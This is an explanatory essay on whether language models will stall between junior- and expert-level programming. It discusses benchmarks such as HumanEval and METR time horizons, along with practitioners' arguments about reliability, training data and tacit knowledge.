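# Will language models plateau between junior-level and expert-level code?

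## The two questions, and how models first learned to write code

A large language model is a computer program that takes the start of a text and estimates how likely each possible next piece is. It writes by repeatedly choosing a likely piece and adding it to the text. Code is also text, so the model can write code the same way. In 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3 could sometimes turn a short description into a simple program. By 2023, its successor GPT-4 produced working code for many small tasks, and programmers had begun to compare it to a junior developer whose work someone senior has to check.

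Two disputes grew out of that change. The first is whether models will stall between junior-level and expert-level code. Some people expect them to, because they think this step is harder than the step from nothing to junior level. Expert-level code is correct, secure and maintainable even when the project is large or the request vague, and it needs little outside checking. The second dispute is whether a system trained to predict the next piece of text can reach human-level general intelligence (AGI), here meaning the ability to do nearly all intellectual work as well as skilled people do. The two often come up in the same argument, but answering one does not settle the other.

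### Prediction, reward and tools

The pieces of text are tokens. A token may be a word, part of a word, or a symbol such as a bracket. During training the model receives a stretch of existing text and gives a probability to each next token, and an algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters, so that the token that really came next becomes more likely. The quantity that the algorithm tries to lower is the cross-entropy loss:

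L = −(1/T) · Σ ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the token at position t, and T is the number of tokens. Suppose a function adds two numbers with the single line `return a + b`, and the model assigns a probability of 0.8 to `return`, 0.7 to `a`, 0.5 to `+` and 0.9 to `b`, each given the tokens before it. Their product, about 0.25, is the model's probability for the whole line. The loss is the average of their negative logs (0.22, 0.36, 0.69 and 0.11), or about 0.34, and half of it comes from the plus sign.

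The formula doesn't measure whether the code works. At the second position, the model gave tokens other than `a` a total probability of 0.3. The loss is the same whether all of that was on `b`, the likely start of the equally correct `b + a`, or on `None`, the likely start of a broken function. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022) reports that the loss on unseen code was a poor predictor of how many programming problems the model could solve.

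Pretraining is the first and broadest training stage, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text and code. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced Codex, an early OpenAI model for programming. Codex started as a GPT model pretrained on general text, then was trained the same way on 159 gigabytes of Python from 54 million public projects on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share their work.

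Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model on scores instead of text to imitate. The model writes several complete attempts at a task, something grades each attempt, and the algorithm makes the tokens of the high-scoring attempts more likely. When a program can compute the grade, for instance by running the code against tests, the reward is called verifiable. If the task is to add two numbers, `a + b` and `b + a` both earn full marks and `a - b` earns none. GPT-4 went through a different kind of RL, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the score reflects people's judgements of the answers. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), this extra stage made little difference to the model's exam results, which seemed to come mostly from pretraining. How much verifiable rewards add is a separate and more disputed question.

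A coding agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. It can open and edit files, run the program, and receive any error message as new input. A model that answers only once doesn't receive an error message when its code crashes.

### From GPT-3 to GPT-4

To measure Codex, Chen and colleagues wrote HumanEval, a test of 164 small programming problems. They wrote the problems by hand because the models had trained on much of GitHub, which already holds solutions to many published exercises. Each problem gives the name and inputs of a Python function with a short description in English, and the model must write the body. An average of 7.7 unit tests per problem then run the function on chosen inputs and compare the outputs with the right answers. One easy problem is to return a list with every number increased by one, and Codex solved it in about 90% of attempts. A harder one is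 to undo a scrambling of letters in groups of three, which Codex solved in 0.5% of attempts.

The usual score is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts passes all the tests. Running exactly k attempts gives a noisy figure, so the team drew n = 200 attempts per problem, counted the number c that passed, and computed

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

averaged over the problems, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the chance that k attempts picked at random from the 200 are all wrong. A problem with 20 correct attempts out of 200 contributes 10% to pass@1 and about 66% to pass@10.

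GPT-3 solved 0% of the problems. Codex, with 12 billion parameters, solved 28.8% at the first attempt and 70.2% when given a hundred attempts. A version with further training on correct standalone functions reached 37.7% and 77.5%. The hundred-attempt figures assume that someone can use tests to pick out a correct attempt. Without tests, choosing the attempt with the highest average probability under the model gave the further-trained version a score of 44.5%. Reliable tests therefore added 33 points, because the model had often produced a correct answer that its own probabilities did not identify.

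The same paper describes Codex's limits. Codex had trained on hundreds of millions of lines of code, far more than a programmer sees in a career, yet the team expected a strong student who had just finished an introductory course to outperform it. The team also built problems by chaining together instructions from a set of thirteen simple ones, such as changing a text to lower case or deleting every third character. Each added instruction cut Codex's pass rate by a factor of two to three, whereas a person who can chain two, the team remarked, should be able to chain any number.

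Competitive programming was a much harder test. Contestants read a problem several paragraphs long, often with an irrelevant story, and have to work out an efficient method before they write any code. A server then runs their programs on hidden tests. AlphaCode, from the AI company DeepMind, trained first on 715 gigabytes of code and then on past contest problems. It generated millions of programs for each new problem, according to the review *From Provable Correctness to Probabilistic Generation* (2025). It then discarded those that failed the worked examples in the problem statement, grouped the rest and submitted a few. Li and colleagues simulated ten recent contests on the site Codeforces, each with more than 5,000 entrants, and AlphaCode finished on average within the top 54.3%. Its estimated rating of 1238 put it ahead of 72% of users who had competed in the previous six months. Contestants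 are a self-selected group, so neither figure shows how AlphaCode compares with programmers in general.

GPT-4 was a general model with no special preparation for contests. OpenAI reported that it scored 67.0% on HumanEval at the first attempt, against 48.1% for the earlier GPT-3.5. On LeetCode, a site where people practise for job interviews, it solved 31 of 41 easy problems, 21 of 80 medium ones and 3 of 45 hard ones. Its Codeforces rating was 392, which was below the 5th percentile and less than a third of AlphaCode's, but AlphaCode had specialised training and far more attempts.

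By the end of that year, the best scores on HumanEval were close to the maximum. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Code* (2023) lists 94.4% for LATS, a search procedure built around GPT-4. Scores on the benchmark were somewhat inflated, though, because its tests missed some wrong solutions. When *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) applied some eighty times as many tests to the same problems, GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% to 76.2%, which means that about one in seven of the solutions that had passed were wrong.

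The comparison with a junior developer came from users' impressions. No one had measured GPT-4 against actual juniors doing a junior's job. michaelsalim (2023), in *My New Junior Developer Kinda Sucks*, found that ChatGPT, OpenAI's chat service, got code "80% there" and that practically every line still needed review. The blog post *Software reasoning in GPT-4* tested the model on programming in an invented language and compared its answers with what a junior to mid-level engineer might say. Guo (2023), in *Real-Real-World Programming with ChatGPT*, complained that many writers made sweeping claims after trying a few small, self-contained tasks.

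### What separates junior from expert work

Employers' descriptions are a better guide to the two levels than the metaphor. The Federation for Informatics Professionals (FEDIP), a British body, publishes job profiles for both. Its junior developer writes and tests "simple programs or scripts under the direction of others" and is aware of security but not responsible for it. Its senior developer understands the whole system, helps work out what needs building, runs the finished service and looks for ways to make it more robust.

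Junior and senior developers differ most visibly in the size of their work. Skills England's *Software development technician* describes an occupation that includes junior developers as working on standalone stages of a project. In Civil Service Careers' *software development*, seniors work on larger or more complex systems.

Many engineers put more weight on how well someone handles ambiguity. Rizvi, in *The Software Engineer's Career Ladder*, describes a junior as someone who builds a tightly defined feature, and a senior as someone who works out how to solve a known problem. *What Actually Makes You Senior* (2025) argues that reducing ambiguity is the one core skill, from which the others follow. A mid-level engineer does well with a clear specification, but a senior can also work from a request as vague as "we need to improve performance". HumanEval has no problems like that, because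 a machine-graded test needs a definite right answer, and whoever writes the test has already removed most of the ambiguity.

How much checking the code needs also matters. Firms review senior engineers' code too, but if an expert must read every line, the expert's time limits how much code a firm can use, however fast a model writes it.

The remaining difference shows up months or years later, when somebody has to change the code. In *Towards a Theory of Software Development Expertise*, Baltes and Diehl (2018) surveyed 335 developers, who described expert code as well structured, readable and maintainable, among other things. One respondent said that anyone can write Java a machine can process, and that the skill lies in writing code a stranger can follow. Tests of the code's current behaviour are a poor measure of these qualities.

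The essay *Let's talk about LLMs* takes up an old argument by the software engineer Fred Brooks that the hard part of software is specifying, designing and testing it. By Brooks's rule of thumb, coding takes only one-sixth of the time on a software task, so even if it took no time at all, the task would be done only 1.2 times as fast. That limit applies to a tool that only writes code. An agent that also drafts the design and runs the tests works on the other five-sixths too, and the question becomes how well it does that work.

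### Harder by which measure

"Harder" has no meaning here until someone picks a unit, and the common units can give opposite verdicts on the same history.

The first step took roughly three years, from GPT-3 in 2020 to GPT-4 in March 2023. If the second step were equally hard, measured by time, it would have been complete by about the spring of 2026. Whether it was depends largely on what one accepts as expert-level code, so even this simple measure does not settle the question. It also leaves out spending, and a field can keep up its pace for years by paying more for each advance.

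Training compute, meaning the number of calculations that go into training, and its cost in money bring that spending into view. OpenAI found that on a subset of HumanEval problems the pass rate followed an approximate power law,

−E[ln(pass rate)] = α · C⁻ᵏ

where C is the training compute, α and k are positive constants, and E is the average over problems. The company used models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute to fit the curve and predicted GPT-4's results with good accuracy on most of the groups of problems it tried. It left out the 15 hardest problems and did not publish GPT-4's actual compute.

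Both sides of the dispute can cite a power law of this form. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten times the compute halves the left-hand side. With each tenfold increase, a typical pass rate of 50% would rise to 71%, then 84%, then 92%. Each step would cost ten times as much money as the one before and add fewer percentage points. Optimists can point to the straight line this trend makes on logarithmic axes, while sceptics can point to the rising cost of smaller gains.

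Engineering effort is a third unit, and it depends heavily on whether a machine can grade the work. For the improved Codex, Chen and colleagues collected about 10,000 problems from contest and interview sites and 40,000 more from functions in real projects, all with automatic tests. When they trained a model for the reverse task, describing existing code in English, they had no program that could grade the descriptions, so they graded 1,640 by hand. Maintainability and good judgement about vague requests also look hard to grade automatically. The second step might therefore need little compute but a lot of work from people who build tasks and judge results.

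Most everyday intuitions measure programming skill by the years a person needs to acquire it. In *Teach Yourself Programming in Ten Years*, Norvig argues that there are no real shortcuts, despite the many books that promise to teach Java in 24 hours. He cites research that puts expertise at about ten years in fields from chess to neuropsychology. Programmers have also long repeated that a novice becomes an expert after 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of full-time work. Even for people, though, years are an imprecise measure of skill. Baltes and Diehl found that experience and expertise do not necessarily go together, and *Assessing Practitioner Beliefs about Software Engineering* (2020) cites a study in which years of experience predicted productivity and quality poorly.

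The link between how long people take to learn a skill and how hard it is to learn is even looser for models. GPT-4 scored around the 90th percentile on a simulated bar exam, for which people study for years, but below the 5th percentile on Codeforces. Codex failed at chains of instructions that a beginner could follow. A model may learn a skill that takes people ten years before, after, or at the same time as one they find easy, so human training time is weak evidence in either direction.

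### What would count as a plateau

People who predict a plateau may mean a stop, in which new models write no better code than old ones over several generations and on any fair measure. They may also mean a slowdown, in which models keep improving, but by less each year or by less for each multiple of compute.

Models could stop becoming more reliable even while they improve rapidly in other ways. They seem to be taking on ever longer tasks, judging by their time horizons (the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that they complete at a given success rate), but the share of results with a hidden fault might never drop below, say, one in twenty. Someone would then have to check every result, because nobody would know which ones were faulty. If the rate were one in two thousand, a firm might sensibly check only a sample. Engineers count such improvements in nines. Each tenfold cut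 in the failure rate, such as going from 90% to 99% success, adds one nine. A model stuck at one nine could write an entire application in an afternoon, but a senior engineer would still need to review it, which is why the early comparison with a junior was apt.

A system that scores 94.4% on HumanEval has less than six points left to gain, so a flat line after that reflects the limit of the test rather than any of these. It would also be a mistake to assume that a score near the top means the system rarely fails. GPT-4's score fell under stricter tests, which showed that a high score can hide a failure rate that matters.

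### Where the two questions meet

Expert coding could arrive without general intelligence. Code is plentiful, a computer can run it in seconds, and tests supply a verifiable reward, which most intellectual work lacks. AlphaCode was an early example of such uneven skill. It was far better than GPT-4 at contest problems but useless for a bar exam. But if expert coding includes finding out what a customer wants and which problem is worth solving, then much of it is not specific to code, and a system that did all of it well would be closer to general intelligence than a contest winner is.

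The link is stronger in the other direction. AGI, in the sense used here, must be able to program as part of doing nearly all intellectual work, so a system that never gets past junior-level code falls short of it. A lasting plateau in code would therefore also answer the second question, at least for systems of that design.

The phrase "trained to predict the next token" describes GPT-3, but it leaves out much of how later systems work. GPT-4 was also trained on human feedback, and later systems add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and the tools of a coding agent. If such a system reaches expert level, that will not show that prediction alone was enough, and a proof that prediction alone must fall short would not settle what the combined systems can do.

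## The case that expert code is the harder step

People who expect the step to expert-level code to be harder than the step to junior-level code usually argue from reliability, training data, or tacit knowledge, meaning what programmers know but don't write down. Most of them expect models to reach expert level slowly, but a few think models never will.

### The march of nines

In October 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Andrej Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI who led self-driving at Tesla from 2017 to 2022 (*Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*). Karpathy described making a product reliable as "a march of nines". A demo that works 90% of the time has only the first nine, he said, and "every single nine is the same amount of work."

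He took this rule from self-driving. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University had a truck driving itself on roads in 1986. In about 2014, a self-driving Waymo car took him around Palo Alto without a mistake, and he thought the technology was nearly ready. Tesla's system then gained two or three nines of reliability during his five years there (he wasn't sure which), and it still needed more. In 2025 he still considered the problem unsolved. Few driverless cars were on the roads, and they did not pay for themselves. He also suspected that remote staff helped the cars more than passengers realised, though he said he had no inside knowledge of Waymo.

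Karpathy expects a long gap between demonstration and product wherever failure does serious harm, including in production software, where one mistake can expose the Social Security numbers of millions of people. He exempted vibe coding, in which someone asks for a program in plain English and lets the model write it. Patel observed that a human driver makes a mistake about once in seven years, and that a coding agent, which writes constantly, would produce seven years' worth of output much sooner. Karpathy replied that general software is in some ways "a much harder problem" than driving, which is only one of the thousands of things people do.

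Suppose junior-level code corresponds to one nine of reliability (90%) and expert-level code to four (99.99%). If every nine takes the same amount of work, the second step takes three times as much as the first. Under this rule, progress continues, but the same work yields smaller gains in percentage points. The rule doesn't determine how long each nine takes, because a company can put more people and computers on the problem or hand part of the work to AI. A fair test would track the failure rate on a fixed set of realistic tasks and check whether equal effort keeps dividing it by ten.

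The argument assumes that each additional nine in software takes as much work as the one before, as Karpathy says it did at Tesla. He offered his experience but no measurements. The argument also assumes that the model itself must supply most of the nines. A test or a colleague can catch a faulty change before release, whereas a driver cannot undo a collision, so the code's author may need fewer nines than a car does. But errors add up over a long task, so each step has to be more reliable.

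Patel objected that language models already have the basic perception and common sense that self-driving teams had spent much of their time on. Using a model in a new field might then be like taking a working self-driving car to a new city, which is hard but doesn't take ten years. Karpathy was not fully persuaded, because he still saw many gaps in what the models understood. But he granted that software is "a million times easier than anything that touches the physical world" and said he would expect much faster adoption there. The analogy therefore supports the claim that later gains will need a lot of work more than the claim that they will take as many years as they did for cars.

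He himself forecast that it would take about a decade to build an agent you could hire like an intern, with a lasting memory and the ability to operate a computer. He called the remaining problems "tractable" and "surmountable" but difficult, and said the decade was an intuition from some fifteen years in the field.

### Code that nobody has written before

Karpathy had just released nanochat, about 8,000 lines of code that cover every stage of building a small imitation of ChatGPT. He wrote it in just over a month, with little help from coding agents.

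Karpathy's nanochat program trains a model on eight processors at once, and these have to combine their corrections to the model's parameters. Most programmers use a standard component for this, but Karpathy had written a replacement that suited his program better. The coding agents kept trying to bring the standard component back. They also added error handling he didn't need and called outdated functions. He could clean up the results, but he judged the agents "not net useful" for the project and relied mainly on autocomplete, which finishes a line the programmer has begun.

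Agents did help with two parts of nanochat: a routine report and a new version, in the programming language Rust, of the component that splits text into tokens. Karpathy was fairly new to Rust, but he had tests to compare the new version with a Python version that he fully understood.

Karpathy concluded that models are "not very good at code that has never been written before". This was one reason for his long forecast, since building better AI systems requires writing such code. Patel pointed out that the techniques in nanochat were probably in published papers. Karpathy answered that the models knew the techniques but could not fit them to the assumptions of his program. Unfamiliar code in this sense is common, because a large project can combine well-known parts in a unique way.

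The nanochat experience supports the claim that expert code is the harder step only if the agents failed because the code was unusual, and not simply because the models of 2025 were weak. If the unusual code was the cause, newer models should improve fastest on common kinds of code and continue to have trouble with unusual projects. One expert's month with one program is not enough to distinguish between the two explanations, but his experience with later models helps somewhat.

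### Karpathy's revision

Within weeks of the interview, Karpathy changed how he worked. The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"* covers a post he published in January 2026. In November he was still writing about 80% of his code by hand and leaving the rest to agents, and in December the proportions reversed. He called this the biggest change to his way of coding in roughly two decades and thought the agents had crossed "some kind of threshold of coherence".

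Karpathy put it more strongly in February, in a statement that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted on his blog. He wrote that "coding agents basically didn't work before December and basically work since", though with "a number of asterisks". He attributed the change to higher quality, better coherence over long stretches and more tenacity, which let agents get through large tasks.

Here he retracts his October view that agents did not work and that autocomplete was the better tool for most of his code. His forecast of a decade was for a fuller digital employee, so better coding agents do not refute it. But he had not foreseen how much they would improve within two months, which counts against his timing.

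The reliability argument still holds, because it concerns what remains to be done after a system basically works. In the January post Karpathy still advised anyone with code that matters to watch the agents "like a hawk". He wrote that their mistakes had shifted from syntax errors to "subtle conceptual errors that a slightly sloppy, hasty junior dev might do". They made wrong assumptions and built on them without checking, did not ask for clarification or object when they should have, and sometimes wrote 1,000 lines where 100 would do. By this description the agents of early 2026 still wrote junior-level code, though far more of it and for larger tasks.

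The change was sudden, but a modest improvement in reliability could have caused it. Suppose a task takes an hour by hand, and reviewing an agent's attempt takes 20 minutes, after which the programmer must do the task by hand if the attempt is bad. At a success rate of 30%, using the agent takes 62 minutes on average, which is slower than working by hand. At 40%, it takes 56 minutes, which is faster.

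In March 2026 Karpathy returned to the problem that agents had handled badly in October. He built a system called autoresearch, which, as Willison describes it, has a coding agent run hundreds of experiments to find better ways of training nanochat. The agent edits the training program, runs it for up to five minutes, and keeps the change if a score of the model's quality improves. Fortune (2026) reported that it ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements. Karpathy had considered the project fairly well tuned already, but when he applied all 20 to a larger model, training took 11% less time.

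This weakens the claim that agents cannot contribute to unusual code. Yet only about 3% of the experiments produced an improvement, and the system could easily use the score to discard the rest. In October Karpathy had complained mostly about bloat, style and disregard for his program's assumptions, and the score measures none of these. The experiment shows that agents can succeed on unfamiliar code when a computer can grade each attempt, but not how well they do when an expert has to grade it.

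### The code that models do not see

David Heinemeier Hansson created Ruby on Rails, a widely used web application toolkit, and is chief technology officer of 37signals. Around the start of 2025, he compared AI to a "superb" junior programmer who knows syntax encyclopedically but tends to write overcomplicated and subtly faulty code. According to Villpress' *Ruby on Rails Creator Says AI Coding Tools Are 'Superb Junior Programmers'*, he had used the models for a year without seeing them produce great code in any field he knew well.

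Hansson blamed the training data. Much of the public writing about code is basic tutorials and simplified answers on Q&A sites, some of it by people who know little more than their readers. Senior programmers began with the same material, but then spent years on their employers' private code, where they had to weigh trade-offs that tutorials leave out, such as whether a quick solution today will make the next change harder. He therefore thought the next big leap was unlikely until models had trained on a vast amount of corporate code, and he couldn't see how that would happen. Still, he did not rule it out, and he hoped that models would mature as the best juniors do and that his post would soon look dated.

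The argument holds only if private code contains lessons that public code lacks and models have no other way to learn them. The first premise is only partly convincing. Models have trained on public projects as well as tutorials since Codex, and public code includes serious commercial software. Rails itself is public, as is Liquid, a program for generating web pages that, according to Willison, Shopify's chief executive wrote in 2005 and the company still maintains. Hansson can reply that such projects are a small share of the whole, or that finished code rarely records why its programmers rejected the alternatives. The second premise depends on whether reinforcement learning can teach models the same lessons through practice on graded tasks.

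Access to private code is also changing. GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) states that GitHub does not train AI models on the stored contents of private repositories, the online folders that hold a project's code. From 24 April 2026, however, it may train on what individual users type into Copilot, its coding assistant, and on what Copilot returns, unless they opt out. This data can include fragments of private code, but the change excludes business customers, whose code Hansson had in mind. The Decoder's *GitHub will use Copilot interaction data to train AI models* adds that GitHub had tested the idea with data from Microsoft employees and that users then accepted more of Copilot's suggestions. The higher acceptance rate shows that programmers found the suggestions more useful, but not that the model had learned to design large systems.

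Other companies are looking for private code directly:

- Leaders at Microsoft, which owns GitHub, think they can build coding models from the work of the company's roughly 100,000 software engineers, as The Information reported.
- Google has offered to buy code from some developers of Android apps, according to 404 Media's *Google Is Quietly Buying Code From Play Store Developers to Train AI*.
- TechSpot described a growing market in the source code, emails and internal messages of failed startups.

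These efforts suggest that AI companies share Hansson's view that private code is valuable. They also suggest that the companies could ease the shortage he described by paying for private code and getting permission to use it.

The strong form of his prediction looks wrong. In January 2026, Hansson wrote in *Promoting AI agents* that agents could make "production-grade contributions to real-life code bases" and that their code was "leagues ahead" of what models had produced at the beginning of 2025. He attributed the improvement partly to better models but more to tools that let agents run tests and search documentation, and he did not credit corporate code. Such code may still have contributed, since AI companies seldom publish full lists of their training data.

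A weaker form still fits his experience. In the same post he said he was nowhere near having agents write 90% of his code if he kept to his standards of quality and cohesion. Slashdot's *Ruby on Rails Creator Says AI Coding Tools Still Can't Match Most Junior Programmers* (2026) reports a podcast in which he compared AI's coding ability to "a flickering light bulb" and said that people had written 95% of one of his company's new products. Slashdot ran the item nine days after his post, but he may have recorded the podcast before writing the post. The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter and podcast, later presented him as someone who works through agents first and barely writes code by hand, six months after he had described typing all of it himself. It added that his standards had not changed. A senior programmer who supervises agents closely could work this way, so the change doesn't show that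 the agents had reached his level.

### What nobody writes down

According to the tacit-knowledge argument, much of what a senior developer uses is not in any code. On this view, buying enough better code might fix a shortage of good training examples, but it would not supply that knowledge.

In *Expert Beginners and Lone Wolves will dominate this early LLM era*, Jeff Geerling (2026) drew on his years as a technical architect, planning software projects and guiding their developers. He had used two small language models on his own computer to help move 13,000 comments from an old version of his blog to a new one. He gave them a short list of requirements, and within a minute or two they returned code that ran. He would have expected a small team to take a day or more. He finished the job in a few evenings.

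The models also made mistakes that Geerling knew from managing people. They missed requirements that seemed obvious in hindsight, chose workable but poor designs, and optimized code that would run only once. He concluded that even the best models "will never be good at the other 80% of work" in such a project. That work needs people who have brought down a site with a bad query, or faced an angry colleague after a Friday release ruined the weekend.

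His evidence is much narrower than his conclusion. The models he tried had 20 and 30 billion parameters and ran on a desktop computer, so their mistakes are weak evidence about the strongest systems of 2026. The 80% figure is not a measurement, since elsewhere in the post he estimates that coding was about half of this project. But the argument does not depend on the exact share, and others have reached the same conclusion in a different way.

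In *An LLM is like a Well-Read, Skilled Junior*, Justin Skycak finds models helpful for collecting ideas and for building what an expert has fully specified. The step between them is turning an idea into a specification, which he puts at 99% of the job at a sufficiently senior level. Much of the knowledge this step requires is not public, and people acquire it over years in a particular field. A gifted junior without it may deliver a program that runs well but does not solve the problem, and may not notice. Skycak thinks people who expect models to manage this step in a couple of years underestimate how far there is to go. He expects AI to remain far from covering the whole process for a long time, though he allows that it might get there.

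The argument needs different premises for different kinds of knowledge. One kind is context, such as why a customer wants a feature or which old component engineers are afraid to change. Context would hold models back permanently only if they could neither read it nor ask for it. Firms record much of it in emails and internal messages, which is why there are buyers for the archives of failed startups. Karpathy's complaint that agents did not ask for clarification also suggests that they could have obtained some of the missing context by asking. If context is the main obstacle, agents should do much better once they can search a firm's records and question its staff.

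Judgement is harder to hand over, because an architect who has seen a design fail may recognise the danger in a new one without being able to state a rule. This argument depends on the premise that models cannot gain the same ability from simulated projects or from written accounts of other people's failures. If that is true, agents with all the relevant documents will still choose worse designs than experienced people, and the difference will be greatest on vague requests and in changes made months later.

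Responsibility is separate from coding skill. A firm may insist that a named person answer for a release, however good the agent's code is. If so, people will stay in charge of software even after models write it expertly, and their presence will not be evidence of a plateau.

Geerling's "never" is the only claim of impossibility among these arguments and the hardest to support with evidence. A single system that reliably completed vague requests in an unfamiliar firm would refute it, but repeated failures would not confirm it because they would be equally consistent with Karpathy's view that the remaining problems are difficult but tractable.

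## The case that expert code lies on the same trend

Many people who expect no plateau think expert code is the same kind of thing as junior code. They see a large project as a long chain of small steps, so a model that fails less often at each step can finish a longer chain. If they are right, expert work requires more of the same improvement that models have shown for years.

Most of the evidence comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that tests AI models. According to METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), agents often seem to struggle more with stringing actions together than with the skills or knowledge needed for single steps. METR therefore tracks each model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take skilled people.

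### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses 170 tasks from three collections, all scored by a program. Sixty-six take a person one to 30 seconds. In one of these, the person picks the shell script out of four file names. Another 97 take one minute to 30 hours. One of these, which takes about 56 minutes, is to work out from examples the rules for converting data from one format to another, then write a program that does the conversion. The last seven are machine learning research problems that take eight hours each.

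To time the tasks, METR hired software engineers, machine-learning specialists and security experts with about five years' experience on average. They generally got the same instructions and tools as the agents and worked as fast as they could. METR recorded more than 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours, and used the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. For the 21 tasks without human timings, it used researchers' estimates.

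Each agent then tried each task about eight times. If a task gave partial scores, the team counted an attempt as a success when it reached a level based on human performance. For each agent, it fitted a logistic curve:

p = σ(β · (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes people time t, and h and β are the values that best fit the agent's results. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The parameter β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With natural logarithms, an h of 320 minutes and an illustrative β of 0.86, the curve gives an 80% chance on 64-minute tasks, 50% on 320-minute tasks and 20% on 1,600-minute tasks.

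The two hours in a two-hour horizon refer to how long a task takes people, and agents usually finish several times faster. An agent's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of current measurements, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, whose horizon on the original tasks was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest.

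Kwa and colleagues found that the time humans take on a task predicted the models' average success rate well (R² of about 0.8). The curves fitted fairly well for tasks lasting from seconds to hours, except for a jump at about one minute, where one collection of tasks ends and another begins. The results showed neither of the signs we would expect if expert work required an ability that models lack: success collapsing beyond some length of task, or horizons that stopped growing as they approached it.

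### From two seconds to sixteen hours

In January 2026 METR enlarged the suite to 228 tasks, increased the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31, and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. In the table below, the values from GPT-4 to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 come from that update (METR, 2026), and GPT-2's comes from Kwa and colleagues. Lee (2026) took the figures for Claude Opus 4.6 from METR's page in April for *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*.

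| Model | Date | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | not given |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
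| Claude Mythos Preview | early 2026 | at least 16 hours | not given |

The last value is a lower bound. When METR added an early version of Mythos Preview to its page in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The table also mixes January figures with values from after March 2026, when METR corrected a modelling mistake.

The estimated doubling time of the horizon depends on the starting year. From 2019 on, the horizon doubled every 196 days, which METR rounds to seven months. That estimate uses the old suite's values for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, because METR did not run those models on the new tasks. For models released since 2023, all of which METR tested on the new suite, the doubling time is 131 days, or a little over four months, with a confidence interval of 107 to 161 days. For models released since 2024, it is 89 days, but this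 estimate is based on the fewest models and METR published no interval for it.

The choice of tasks matters too. For the same two recent periods, the old suite gave doubling times of 165 and 109 days. The new suite gave a steeper trend because it lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. METR thinks the difficulty of the new tasks is probably distributed slightly differently. Kwa and colleagues also tried their method on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real issues from public software projects, and got a doubling time of around 70 days, about half the 143 days that their own tasks gave for models from 2024. The estimated growth rates differ, but the rise is roughly exponential in every case.

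In November 2026 METR expanded its test suite with tasks that take people far longer, along with more open-ended ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of public models with the new suite, on work relevant to AI research. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays The Information's account that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of the tasks models could finish was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

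In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR staff member calculated in early 2026 that the older trend, from 2019 to 2025, implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. That is only about half a work week, although METR measured the horizon on different tasks.

### The two steps in doublings

In these figures, the horizon doubled faster beyond junior-level code than on the way to it. From GPT-2 to GPT-4, it grew from 2 seconds to 210 seconds (3.5 minutes), a factor of 105, or 6.7 doublings, in about four years. From GPT-4 to Mythos Preview, it grew from 3.5 minutes to at least 960 minutes, a factor of at least 274, or 8.1 doublings, in about three years. The average doubling time fell from a little over seven months to about four and a half. One Useful Thing's *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)* also counts eight doublings between GPT-4 and the point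 where METR could no longer measure accurately.

A barrier just past junior level should have slowed this growth, but growth sped up. The count is rough, though. GPT-2's two seconds come from the old suite, which puts GPT-4 at 5.4 minutes. With that value, the steps before and after GPT-4 are almost equal, at 7.3 and 7.5 doublings. GPT-4's confidence interval alone could shift the boundary between them by about one doubling in either direction. METR's March correction matters less, since even changing the final value by a fifth would move the total by only a third of a doubling.

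A bigger difficulty is that nobody has shown that expert-level code begins at 16 hours. Kwa and colleagues extrapolated to tasks that take a month, or 167 working hours. If expert-level code begins there, the second step takes 11.5 doublings, about 1.7 times as many as the first. At four and a half months per doubling, it would take a little over four years, about as long as the first step took.

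Doublings may not be equal units of capability either. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that anyone who claims AI is improving exponentially or hitting a wall needs a scale on which each unit is the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius is the same rise in temperature. He thinks no such scale exists for AI. Going from one-week to two-week tasks might require a much larger improvement than going from one-minute to two-minute tasks, or a smaller one.

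### Why the growth might be exponential

No one knows what causes the trend, which makes it a less reliable guide to the future. In one proposed explanation, a task is a series of subtasks, and longer tasks have more of them. If an agent fails each subtask with probability f, and any failure ruins the task, it completes a task of n subtasks with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. For small f, this falls to 50% when n is about 0.69/f, so halving f doubles the time horizon.

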